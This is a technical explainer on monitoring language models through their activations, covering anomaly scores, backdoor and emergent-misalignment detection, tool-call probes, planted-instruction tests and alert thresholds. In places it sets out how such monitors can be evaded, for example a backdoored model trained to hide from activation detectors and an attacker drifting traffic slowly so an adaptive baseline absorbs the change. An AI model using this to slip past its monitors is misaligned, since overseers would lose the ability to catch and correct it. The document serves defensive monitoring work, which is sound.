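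The Mahalanobis distance scored an average of 0.82 across the tasks on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. A count of SAE features that had never fired on the trusted questions also scored 0.74 on Llama. The two detectors' results had a correlation of 0.99 across datasets and layers, so using both would add little. Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors based on attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if part of the activation were different. These sometimes worked where the other detectors failed, but combining the attribution estimates with the activations did not improve the average score.

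The best averages, 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, came from a detector that could examine the whole unlabelled test set before scoring it. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also reports better results from scoring examples in batches than one at a time. Batch scoring is possible in a daily review, but a live monitor that has to stop an answer can't wait for a batch.

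EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* found that detection performance depended mostly on the distance between the average Alice and Bob activations, relative to the total variance. These averages were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. The group concluded that a model could develop behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it, and lowered the work's priority.

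### Results from 2026

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, found a similar pattern with backdoors. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.94 on a version of Gemma with a fixed phrase as its trigger, but only 0.55 when the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer. Their method scored at least 0.98 in both cases. It makes many small changes to the model's weights and measures how the probability of the model's answer changes. If the model is working normally, that probability should rise and fall with the probabilities of its answers to trusted examples.

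The method also scored 1.00 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation detectors, compared with 0.66 for Mahalanobis distance, but that model was not trained to evade the new method. The method is much slower than reading activations because it requires repeated runs and gradient calculations. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor to choose which cases get the slower check, but that first stage would miss many of the attacks that use the software-engineer trigger.

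A label-free score can also help a trained classifier detect failures that were not in its training data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, a separate language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. They tested it on seven kinds of failure left out of its training data, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lies about tool use. When the guard was a version of Gemma 2 9B, it detected 38.8 percent of the failures on average, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent on familiar conversations. Adding a Mahalanobis score from the guard's activations raised this to 44.8 percent.

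### Unusual is not the same as harmful

The extra detections came with more false alarms. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which was missing from the training data, the guard model alone flagged none of them, while the combined monitor flagged 98.4 percent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls a change in the inputs covariate shift, and a change in which label is right for an input semantic shift. Translation is a covariate shift because it changes the inputs but leaves them just as harmless, and a distance score can't distinguish it from a semantic shift.

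New topics and formats cause the same problem. When Chen and colleagues added two unfamiliar sets of harmless text to their tests, one of their detectors had an AUROC that ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 across models. At 0.27, the detector usually scores a harmless example higher than a harmful one.

A few labelled examples can fix much of this problem. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to Feng and colleagues' reference data cut the false-positive rate on Swahili to 7.6 percent without lowering the average detection rate. Chen and colleagues adjusted the scores in each cluster using 1 percent of the harmful data and 1 percent of the new harmless data, which raised AUROC to at least 0.96. In both cases the labelled examples came from the same sources as the test data, so another new language or topic could cause the problem again.

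Harmful activity can also look ordinary. Min and colleagues hid malicious code in material that a model had to process. On Llama 3 8B, their monitor caught all of it in emails, where code is out of place, but only 43 percent in programming questions. On the same model, it flagged at least 92 percent of jailbreaks that cast the model as an unrestricted character, but only 27 percent of harmful requests in plain words. The monitor seems to have responded more to the odd framing than to the harm.

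Even unfamiliar behaviour may be hard to detect from activations at the layer a monitor reads. When Feng and colleagues added the Mahalanobis score, their detection of insecure code rose only from 0 to 1.8 percent. They suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training data.

### A baseline that follows the drift

An operator can reduce false alarms by updating the average and covariance as traffic changes, but the baseline also adapts to a fault that develops slowly. Suppose the baseline has a half-life of one day and a feature's average rises by 0.1 standard deviations a day. The baseline trails the feature by about 1.44 days, so the feature appears only about 0.14 standard deviations too high. After 100 days, the feature's average has risen by 10 standard deviations without setting off an alarm. An attacker could cause such a drift by sending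 slightly more unusual requests each day. A threshold that adapts to recent scores has the same weakness.

A second, fixed baseline would reveal the drift. But as harmless changes in the traffic added up, much of it would look unusual compared with that baseline, so someone has to rebuild the baseline from time to time, preferably from traffic that people have checked.

Neither baseline helps if the fault is present from the start. In one of Min and colleagues' tests, a Llama model already showed its backdoor behaviour on ordinary prompts. Normal and triggered activations nearly overlapped, and 77 percent of the attacks got through. The researchers left this model out of their main average because their method assumes that a backdoor stays hidden until it is triggered.

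### Choosing what people review

These errors make an anomaly score a poor basis for refusing a request, but it can still help reviewers choose which conversations to read. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and a detector finds 48 percent of them at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, as the Mahalanobis distance did on average in Chen and colleagues' tests. Reviewers would read 543 responses and find 48 harmful ones. A random sample of 543 would include about five.

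A false alarm in a review queue takes only a few minutes to check, and it can improve the detector. If a reviewer finds that a sudden cluster of alerts came from customers writing in Swahili, the operator can add some of those conversations to the baseline. Johnston and colleagues likewise think the methods may be effective where the stakes are low. Reviewers also need some randomly chosen conversations, because a harmful request that looks ordinary will be near the bottom of a queue sorted by strangeness.

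## Debugging a model with feature readings

An alert shows that a model has probably misbehaved, but not why. Feature readings can narrow the search to a few internal signals. The engineer then has to change those signals and rerun the model, because a feature can be active during a fault without contributing to it.

### A calculator nobody asked for

Suppose a bank runs an agent on an open model and gives the agent a loan calculator. A customer asks "What is a 30-year fixed mortgage?", and the agent calls the calculator, although the customer only needs an explanation. The numbers in this example are invented.

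The engineer collects 100 questions on which the agent made this mistake and 100 similar ones that it answered directly. The engineer replays them and logs the SAE features active at the last token of each prompt, after the agent has read the question but before it starts writing an answer or a call. Comparing the two groups is more useful than looking at any single bad run, where the strongest features mostly concern mortgages and banking and are just as strong when the agent behaves well.

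| Feature's label | Fires in bad runs | Fires in good runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages and home loans | 97% | 95% |
| Start of a function call | 94% | 3% |
| Quantities with units | 88% | 21% |
| Polite requests | 41% | 44% |

The function-call feature separates the groups best, but it probably represents the decision to call a tool, and switching it off could stop necessary calls too. The quantities feature is a better lead because it may show what prompted the decision. As a quick test, the engineer changes "30-year" to "long-term", and the agent answers directly. So the number matters, but removing it removes everything the model computes from it, not only the quantities feature.

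To test the feature itself, the engineer switches it off while the model generates, by changing the activation at every token:

h ← h − f_i d_i

Here f_i is the feature's activation on that token and d_i is its direction in the SAE's decoder. This edit doesn't change the rest of the activation, including the part that the SAE can't reconstruct. Replacing h with a full SAE reconstruction would remove that part too, which could change the agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the feature.

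| Change | Unneeded calls on the 100 bad questions | Correct calls on 100 real calculations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 98 |
| Another feature of similar strength off | 91 | 97 |
| Quantities feature off | 27 | 64 |
| New tool description | 4 | 97 |

With no change, the agent repeats the mistake on only 92 of the questions, because it chooses its words partly at random and the engineer had selected runs that went wrong. Switching off an unrelated feature makes almost no difference, so the drop to 27 isn't just the effect of disturbing the model. But the agent also needs the quantities feature for real calculations, and leaving it off would lose a third of them. So the engineer looks for whatever links numbers to the calculator and finds a tool description that reads "use for questions about loan amounts, rates or terms". Changing it to "use only when the customer asks for a figure that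 has to be calculated" fixes the fault.

The engineer then keeps both sets of questions as a regression check and runs it whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change. The check fails if the agent makes more than eight unneeded calls in 100, which would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time if the true rate stayed at 4 percent. The check should also include some questions the engineer didn't use while looking for the fault, in case the new description works only on the original ones. It measures the agent's behaviour rather than the feature's activation because a new model would need a new SAE with different features.

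### Watching features in a browser

An engineer can also look for leads while the model is running. miLLM, a server program for interpretability research, runs one layer's activations through an SAE and keeps the 5 to 100 strongest features from each forward pass. It sends them to a browser over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so the server can push updates. The page shows a bar chart of the latest features and a history with the request and token position for each reading. miLLM gives the mean, range and standard deviation of each feature's activations and counts how often the feature has been among the strongest.

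A feature can fire often and still have a low count. If the display keeps 20 features, one that always ranks 21st has a count of zero. The display can therefore suggest a feature to investigate, but comparing good and bad runs requires a log of every active feature. The SAE also has to contain a relevant feature. Google PAIR, a research group, mapped 16,384 features of a Gemma SAE and found that many concerned programming. An engineer at a bank might find fewer that suit the problem.

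The same program can turn features up or down. According to miLLM's *Feature Steering*, it adds a fixed multiple (from −300 to +300) of the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream, and values beyond ±100 frequently make the output repetitive or incoherent. A negative value subtracts the same amount at every token rather than switching the feature off. If the feature has an activation of 12 on one token and 3 on another, a setting of −12 cancels it on the first but pushes it to −9 on the second, a value it never takes in normal use. If the fault disappears, the engineer should repeat the test with the exact subtraction above.

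Monitor, an interface from the research lab Transluce, displays individual neurons instead of SAE features and groups the most active ones by theme. A user reported that a Llama model answered zero when asked how many r's are in "berry". Monitor showed active clusters related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two. The diagnosis is plausible, but it is based on one prompt, and the user did not report testing whether suppressing other neurons would have worked as well.

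### Predicting tool calls

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) of Barclays tested whether a monitor could catch faulty tool use before an agent acts. They took recorded tasks from Nvidia's Nemotron function-calling dataset and stopped each recording just before a decision. They then averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens and converted them to SAE features from several layers. One linear probe predicted whether the next step needed a tool, and another predicted whether the tool would be low risk (such as a search), medium risk (such as writing a file) or high risk (such as sending a message or running a command).

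| Accuracy | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, SAE features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool needed, raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Risk, SAE features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk, raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |

About half the steps needed a tool, so the results for tool need are well above chance. The risk results are less impressive than they look because most tools were low risk. On the steps used to test the SAE probes, always answering "low" would have been right 88.8 percent of the time for GPT-OSS and 86.7 percent for Gemma. The probes found 71 percent of the high-risk actions for GPT-OSS and 69 percent for Gemma. Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy of SAE features because an auditor can inspect the features.

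On 760 of the tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34 percent of the steps that needed one and made unneeded calls on 8 percent of the others. The probe flagged about 75 percent of the missed calls. In the main test, it had detected 74 percent of all steps that needed a tool, so it seems to work about equally well whether or not the model goes on to make the call. This suggests that it mostly detects what the task requires rather than what the model is about to do. This makes it useful for finding mistakes, since a monitor that only predicted the model's next action would predict no call at these steps and so fail to flag the error.

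Unneeded tool calls were much more common on a different set of tasks, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. GPT-OSS made them on 56 percent of the steps that needed no tool, and Gemma on 98.5 percent. The SAE probes correctly predicted whether a step needed a tool 87.7 percent of the time for GPT-OSS and 77.7 percent for Gemma. But the published error rates imply that about 88 percent of all steps needed one, so always predicting "yes" would have been about as accurate as the probe for GPT-OSS and more accurate for Gemma.

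Tatsat and Shater also set the most important features to zero and recorded how the probe's predictions changed. Removing ten features reversed four of ten predictions for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 reversed only one of ten for Gemma, so the Gemma probe's predictions depend on many more features. Ten steps per model is a very small sample. The test also changed only the probe's input, not the model's activations, so it shows which features the probe relies on but not whether the model uses them to choose a tool.

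### Following a trait over time

Some faults develop over a whole conversation, or while a developer is fine-tuning the model (training it further on a narrower dataset). For these, an engineer can track one direction for a trait such as flattery. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced such directions as persona vectors in 2025. To make one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated process starts from a written description of the trait and computes

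v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The averages come from two sets of responses. The model is instructed to show the trait in one set and to avoid it in the other. The dot product of a new activation with v, divided by the length of v, measures how far the activation lies in the direction of v. Adding v to the model's activations while it runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting v weakens it.

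Fine-tuning can shift these readings even on unrelated prompts. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that fine-tuning can effectively add a constant vector to the residual stream, which is the same as steering if the vector points along v. The directions themselves seem fairly stable, as *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions taken from early in a model's original training still steer the finished model.

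In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used feature readings to look for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. They tracked seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. A small classifier, trained on earlier runs, then predicted what share of the model's answers would be misaligned, and a prediction above 6 percent triggered an alarm.

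On three datasets it had not seen, the classifier missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8 percent) and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0 percent). A monitor using a single persona vector for "evil" missed 3.7 percent and wrongly flagged 25.5 percent. The seven directions helped because harmless training can also move a model far. In a matched test, harmless training moved Llama 72 percent as far as dangerous training did, but the classifier's predicted rate of misalignment was 21 percent as high.

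The monitor gave little advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterward in four. Its main benefit is reducing the number of behavioural tests by showing which checkpoints need one. The monitor needs examples of dangerous training from a similar setup. It missed every dangerous checkpoint when Nghiem and colleagues applied it to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without recalibrating it.

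In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model had moved from its usual role as a helpful assistant during a conversation. They had three open models play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard. The axis is a model's average activation when answering as itself minus its average activation across the characters. Neuronpedia (2026), a public site for browsing features, includes a demonstration of this measurement.

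The researchers averaged the reading over each reply in 100 simulated conversations per subject. Models stayed close to their usual role when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. An engineer who sees the reading drop should therefore first check the user message just before the drop.

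Drift does not always lead to harm. Lu and colleagues had models play a character and then asked a harmful question. The first reply's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for only 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

They also tried preventing the drift by capping the activation:

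h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest reading allowed. If τ is 2 and the reading is −1, the formula adds 3v to raise the reading to 2. A reading above 2 stays the same. On two models, this method reduced harmful answers to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent with no overall loss on four tests of ability. But Lu and colleagues chose the layers and τ using these tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new ones.

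### Features that fire together

An SAE can split one concept into several features, and an engineer who tests only one of them may wrongly rule the concept out. All five of Gemma's leading risk features in Tatsat and Shater's study concerned passwords, accounts or logging in. If any one of five such features is enough to trigger a behaviour, the behaviour will continue until all five are switched off at once. When features often fire together, an engineer should therefore test them as a group. One feature may be enough to turn a concept up. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* reports that steering several features for the tower worked only slightly better than steering one well-chosen feature.

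When two features always fire together, an engineer can't tell from the logs which one matters. Suppose a feature that represents years fires on every token where the quantities feature does, because all the bank's test questions mention a loan's length in years. The engineer can write questions with a quantity but no years, such as one about a 5 percent deposit, or switch off each feature in turn. Two features that always fire together may also be copies of one feature in neighbouring layers.

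A change in co-activation between training data and live traffic can reveal a shortcut. Suppose the bank fine-tuned its agent on 1,000 conversations, half of which used the calculator. The quantities feature fired in 450 of the 500 conversations that used the calculator and in 50 of the 500 that didn't, so phi between the feature and calculator use is 0.8. In 1,000 live conversations, 100 need the calculator. The feature fires in 90 of those and in 450 of the 900 that don't need it, so phi between the feature and the need for a calculator is 0.24. An agent that had learned to call the calculator whenever it saw a number would make 450 unneeded calls.

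The tool-use study may contain a shortcut like this. Four of the five leading features in the tool-need probe for GPT-OSS had labels about numbers or measurements. Questions with numbers may really need tools more often, or the dataset may just contain many calculations and requests for financial data. Testing the probe on questions that include numbers but need no tool would help settle this.

### From detection to cause

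A direction that detects a behaviour may have no influence on it. Roy and colleagues, for example, could not correct wrong answers by steering along their probes' directions. Successful steering shows only that a large enough change along a direction can alter the behaviour, not that the model normally uses that direction. An engineer can test whether the direction is necessary by removing it from the activation and checking whether the behaviour stops.

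Suppose an activation has two numbers, one that makes the model refuse and one for formal language. Refused prompts average (1, 2) and accepted ones (0, 0), because the refused prompts in the sample happened to be formal. The difference of means is w = (1, 2). It detects refusals in this sample, and subtracting it steers the model away from them by lowering the refusal number by 1. To remove the direction, the engineer computes

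h ← h − (h·w / w·w) w

This changes the activation for a refused prompt in neutral language from (1, 0) to (0.8, −0.4). Most of the refusal signal remains, so the model may still refuse.

In a 2026 forum post, an independent researcher reported testing directions for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four model families. The study compared directions from a difference of means with directions from logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. According to the post, every direction could steer its behaviour, but removing it did not always reduce the behaviour.

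| Model and behaviour | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Reduced | Reduced |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Rose by 3 points | Reduced |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Reduced | No effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Not reduced | Not reduced at three of four checkpoints |

According to the researcher, some directions mix the behaviour with something else that differs between the groups, such as formality or sentence length. The suggested remedy is to remove the largest source of variation within each group before computing the difference of means. On Gemma, removing the corrected direction lowered refusals by 17 points, whereas removing the original had raised them by 3. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, the engineer can keep the original. Either way, the engineer then removes the chosen direction and checks that the behaviour falls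 by more than chance would explain.

This is one small study, and the researcher chose the 0.8 cut-off using the same results it was meant to predict. The post also reports that every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but its table lists 0.49 for one Mistral direction. The basic warning doesn't depend on these details, because the two-number example shows how a direction can pass the tests for detection and steering but fail the test for necessity.

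If removing a feature doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may still use that signal, because later layers may rebuild it from other parts of the activation. A change in behavior can also mislead if the removal damages the model generally. An engineer can check for this by removing a random direction of similar strength and by testing the model on unrelated tasks.

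## Missed cases, false alarms and changes in the data

Suppose one session in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor flags 93 percent of bad sessions and 5.5 percent of harmless ones. In a million sessions, it catches 93 of the 100 bad ones but also flags about 55,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 590 is correct. At two minutes per alert, a reviewer would spend nearly 20 hours on each bad session found. Even if the monitor caught every bad session, only about one alert in 550 would be correct, so a substantial improvement requires a lower false-positive rate.

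### Adding a second stage

Suppose the operator sends every alert to a second monitor, which flags 90 percent of bad sessions and 1 percent of harmless ones in ordinary traffic. If the two monitors' errors were independent, the second would flag 84 of the 93 bad sessions and 550 of the 55,000 harmless ones. About one in eight of the second monitor's alerts would then be correct.

The errors are probably not independent, because different monitors often wrongly flag the same harmless sessions. For example, a probe and a language model may both flag a security tester's question about a known exploit as an attack. The second monitor would flag about 10,000 harmless sessions if it ran on all the traffic. In the worst case, all of these are among the 55,000 that the first stage passes on, and only one alert in 120 is correct.

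A cascade, in which the second monitor checks only sessions that the first has flagged, catches more bad sessions when the two monitors miss the same ones. Of 100 bad sessions, the first monitor misses seven and the second would miss ten. The cascade catches 83 if they miss entirely different sessions and 90 if the second misses the same seven plus three more. Overlap has the opposite effect when the operator runs both monitors on every session and acts on either alert. Seven bad sessions then go undetected if the misses overlap completely, compared with an average of 0.7 if the errors are independent. Because the result depends on overlap, the operator should test the second stage of a cascade on sessions that the first has flagged, instead of multiplying two rates measured separately.

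### A probe for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested probes meant to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as conversations about medical treatment or investments. The test data was quite unlike the data used to train the probes.

GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training messages. It generated pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, then wrote messages that people in those situations might send, in four languages and several tones and lengths. The researchers discarded messages with ambiguous stakes and those that a word-counting classifier could label from a few telltale words.

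They trained six kinds of probe on layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Four used the last token, the mean, the maximum, or the highest mean over 40 consecutive tokens. The other two were an attention probe and a softmax probe, which gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. The test data was 6,461 conversations from six outside datasets, including chats with an assistant, tool use, medical notes and mental-health posts. GPT-4o labelled these too, and the researchers again discarded unclear cases, which makes the test easier than real traffic.

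The attention, softmax and mean probes performed best, and the last-token probe consistently performed badly. Averaging had failed on Gemini's very long prompts, but these texts had at most 4,000 tokens, and their stakes often depended on the whole conversation.

The attention probe's average AUROC was 0.916, higher than that of every 1-billion-parameter model tested and of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B when prompted to judge the conversations. Prompted versions of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B scored higher than the probe, as did a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55 percent. If one session in 10,000 were high-stakes, about 1 in 230 of the probe's alerts would be correct, compared with about 1 in 180 of the language model's. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that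 neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects users.

The probe needs an estimated 16,000 operations per token, about a millionth of the 16 billion that an 8-billion-parameter model needs. The saving in computation depends on Llama 3.3 70B already running to answer the user. A similar probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.887, so the method does not require a very large model.

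The probes' performance varied widely between datasets. On the mental-health posts, they did worse than nearly all the language models, and the researchers don't know why. Single words could also mislead a probe. One question, about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors, was rated high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency". GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may partly have learned quirks of its labelling, although human labels largely agreed with its labels.

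### High AUROC, many misses

AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would produce far too many alerts. Suppose the scores of harmless and bad cases follow bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)
detection rate = Φ(d − z)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and z is the threshold's distance above the harmless average. For false-positive rates of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent, z is 1.28, 2.33 and 3.09.

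| AUROC | d | Detected at 10% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.916 | 1.95 | 75% | 35% | 13% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 85% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 98% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 4.37 | 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

If a monitor has an AUROC of 0.916, the average bad case scores 1.95 standard deviations above the average harmless one. A threshold set 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average therefore misses most bad cases.

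In an extreme example, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors on an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In each test case, a tool's output contained a planted instruction, and the agent attempted the task ten times. Probes read the activations just after the agent received the instruction and predicted whether the agent would carry it out. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts, but with a threshold set for 5 percent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once.

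With only 38 cases, the true detection rate could be as high as 9 percent, which is still very low. Part of the gap between the AUROC and the detection rate arises because the AUROC compares single attempts, while one high score among ten harmless attempts makes the whole case a false alarm. The threshold therefore has to be higher to limit false alarms.

The monitor with the best AUROC can perform worse at the threshold actually used. In another of Gao's tests, training a monitor for low false-positive rates reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold meant to give 10 percent false alarms, it detected 81 percent of cases instead of 78 and raised fewer false alarms. The result was exploratory, and a similar attempt at the 5 percent threshold made detection much worse.

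### Setting the threshold

An operator can choose the alert threshold based on how many alerts people or a second stage can handle. For example, a limit of 1,000 false alarms per million sessions means a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The operator then scores harmless sessions not used in training and sets the threshold so that at most 0.1 percent of them exceed it. With 10,000 sessions, the threshold is the tenth or eleventh highest score.

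A small sample can put the threshold too low by chance. Suppose the operator uses the highest of m harmless scores. The true false-positive rate exceeds a limit α only if none of the m sessions came from the top α of all harmless scores, which has probability (1 − α)^m. For 95 percent confidence, this has to be at most 0.05, so

m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

The operator needs at least 29 harmless sessions for a false-alarm limit of 10 percent, 59 for 5 percent, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. Using the highest score from these sessions as the threshold can make the monitor miss many of the cases it should catch. Gao had 69 independent harmless examples from McKenzie and colleagues' data. With a limit of 5 percent, a monitor that combined text and activations flagged 0.7 percent of harmless test cases and caught 64 percent of the high-stakes ones, despite an AUROC of 0.957.

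The examples must also be independent, so ten attempts at one task don't count as ten examples. In a test on web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 independent harmless tasks, too few even for a 10 percent limit. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, but the procedure set no threshold and so raised no alarms.

Each additional check on a session adds another chance of a false alarm, as each extra token does when a monitor takes the maximum score. Ten independent checks with a 5 percent false-alarm rate have a 40 percent chance of flagging a harmless session. To keep that chance at 1 percent over 20 independent checks, each check could have a false-alarm rate of only 0.05 percent. In practice, false alarms often repeat within the same session, so the chance of flagging a harmless session is lower than these calculations suggest. An operator can account for this by setting the threshold from the highest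 score in each harmless session.

A probe's score is also not the probability that a real session is bad. Suppose a probe is trained on equal numbers of bad and harmless examples and is well calibrated on such data, so 90 percent of cases scoring 0.9 are bad. If only one session in 10,000 is bad in real traffic, the odds that a session scoring 0.9 is bad fall from 9:1 to 9:9,999, a probability of about 0.09 percent. For a session scoring 0.99, the probability is still only about 1 percent. McKenzie and colleagues' probes were not well calibrated even on balanced data, and mostly gave lower scores than GPT-4o's labels justified.

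### Checking it when bad sessions are rare

The false-positive rate is easy to track in live traffic. When one session in 10,000 is bad, the share of all sessions flagged is almost the same as the share of harmless sessions flagged. If an operator expects 1 percent of sessions to be flagged and sees 3 percent, something has changed, though the cause could be a sudden wave of attacks rather than a higher false-positive rate.

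The detection rate is much harder to measure. In the opening example, the monitor leaves about 945,000 sessions unflagged, seven of them bad. A random sample of 1,000 has less than a 1 percent chance of including one. Reviewers can improve their chances by sampling heavily just below the threshold and lightly elsewhere. If they read one in 10 of the sessions just below the threshold and one in 1,000 of the rest, each bad session they find counts as 10 or 1,000 in the estimate. A single bad session found among the rest can therefore make up most of the estimate.

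The operator can measure the detection rate more directly by planting known bad sessions in the live system and counting the alerts. If the monitor flags 93 of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate is 86 to 97 percent. If it flags 10 of 10, the interval is 69 to 100 percent. These figures apply only to bad sessions that resemble the planted ones, so the operator needs to add new kinds as reviewers discover them.

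### New topics, languages and tasks

All these checks can become outdated when users change what they ask. Kramár and colleagues found that such shifts remain difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers.

When McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on synthetic messages in one language (English, French, German or Hindi) and tested it on another, its accuracy did not change significantly. Moving from synthetic messages to real data hurt the probes more. Adding 32 labelled conversations from the same source as the test data to their training improved them, and with more conversations they outperformed the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers did not give the language models the same extra training, so the comparison favours the probes.

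Agents are harder to monitor because their tasks and tools vary. In Gao's planted-instruction test, thresholds meant to allow 10 percent false alarms produced 18.7 percent for the activation probe and 20 percent for the probe combined with text. If the data used to set the threshold had resembled the test data, there would have been about a 0.2 percent chance of a rate at least as high as the probe's. False-alarm rates can also differ between tasks. At a threshold meant to allow 5 percent false alarms, a text-only monitor flagged 2.7 percent of harmless cases overall but 14 percent of those involving the messaging program Slack.

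Operators can use statistical tests to detect when traffic has drifted, but these tests raise false alarms too. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days without any drift. With fewer than 200 samples a day, the population stability index, a common measure of how far a distribution has moved, raised an alarm almost every day. Correcting for repeated testing reduced false alarms from three other detectors but made them less sensitive. Larger batches are more reliable but delay the warning.

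### After a model update

A model update can break a monitor even if the users and their requests stay the same, because its probe was trained on the old model's activations. Duan trained probes on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then updated the models in 12 ways and ran the unchanged probes again (*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, 2026). The probes covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and whether a model should refuse.

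Quantization lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8 to 3.3 percent of the tests, depending on the method. Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters caused a drop that large in 43 percent of tests, and fine-tuning a quantized model did so in 54 percent. Duan's earlier study found that rounding to 4 bits left few SAE features intact. The methods here round more carefully, and many small errors may cancel when a probe adds up thousands of entries.

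Probes for personal data were the most fragile, with large drops in 57 percent of tests, compared with 8 percent for refusal probes. AUROC again reflected only part of the decline. For high-stakes probes, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.014, but the detection rate at a 1 percent false positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

Most of the signal that the old probes lost was still in the activations, but in a different direction. Probes retrained on the new activations recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through both models, fits a matrix that maps each new activation close to the old one, and applies the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 damaged probes in the test by a lenient standard, which counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or if its total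 AUROC rose above 0.70.

A probe may need a new threshold even if it still ranks cases well. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve and the threshold allows 1 percent false positives. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, AUROC stays the same, but the false-positive rate rises to 15 percent.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set thresholds for 1 percent false positives and then replaced the models with other public versions. Replacing the base Mistral 7B model with its instruction-following version raised the false-positive rate from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while AUROC fell by less than 0.006. This is a larger model change than most operators would make while a monitor is running. The table shows four updates between successive instruction-following models.

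| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Llama 8B, 3 to 3.1 | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen 7B, 2 to 2.5 | 1.0 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Phi mini, 3 to 3.5 | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |

The Mistral update is the most dangerous because the monitor raises fewer alerts while missing half of what it used to catch. An operator who watches only the alert count might mistake this for an improvement. For Llama and Qwen, the default system text changed along with the weights, so the new text may explain part of the difference.

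The simplest check is to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and count how many the monitor flags. In nine tests covering seven of Shire and Kim's updates, resetting the threshold on 1,000 such prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to within about 2 percent of its target. Resetting the threshold needs no new labels, but it cannot restore detection if the update has also made the probe less accurate. To check for that, the operator needs a held-out set of labelled harmful prompts, which Shire and Kim call a canary. If detection has fallen, the operator can run the old labelled examples through the new model and retrain the probe on the resulting activations.

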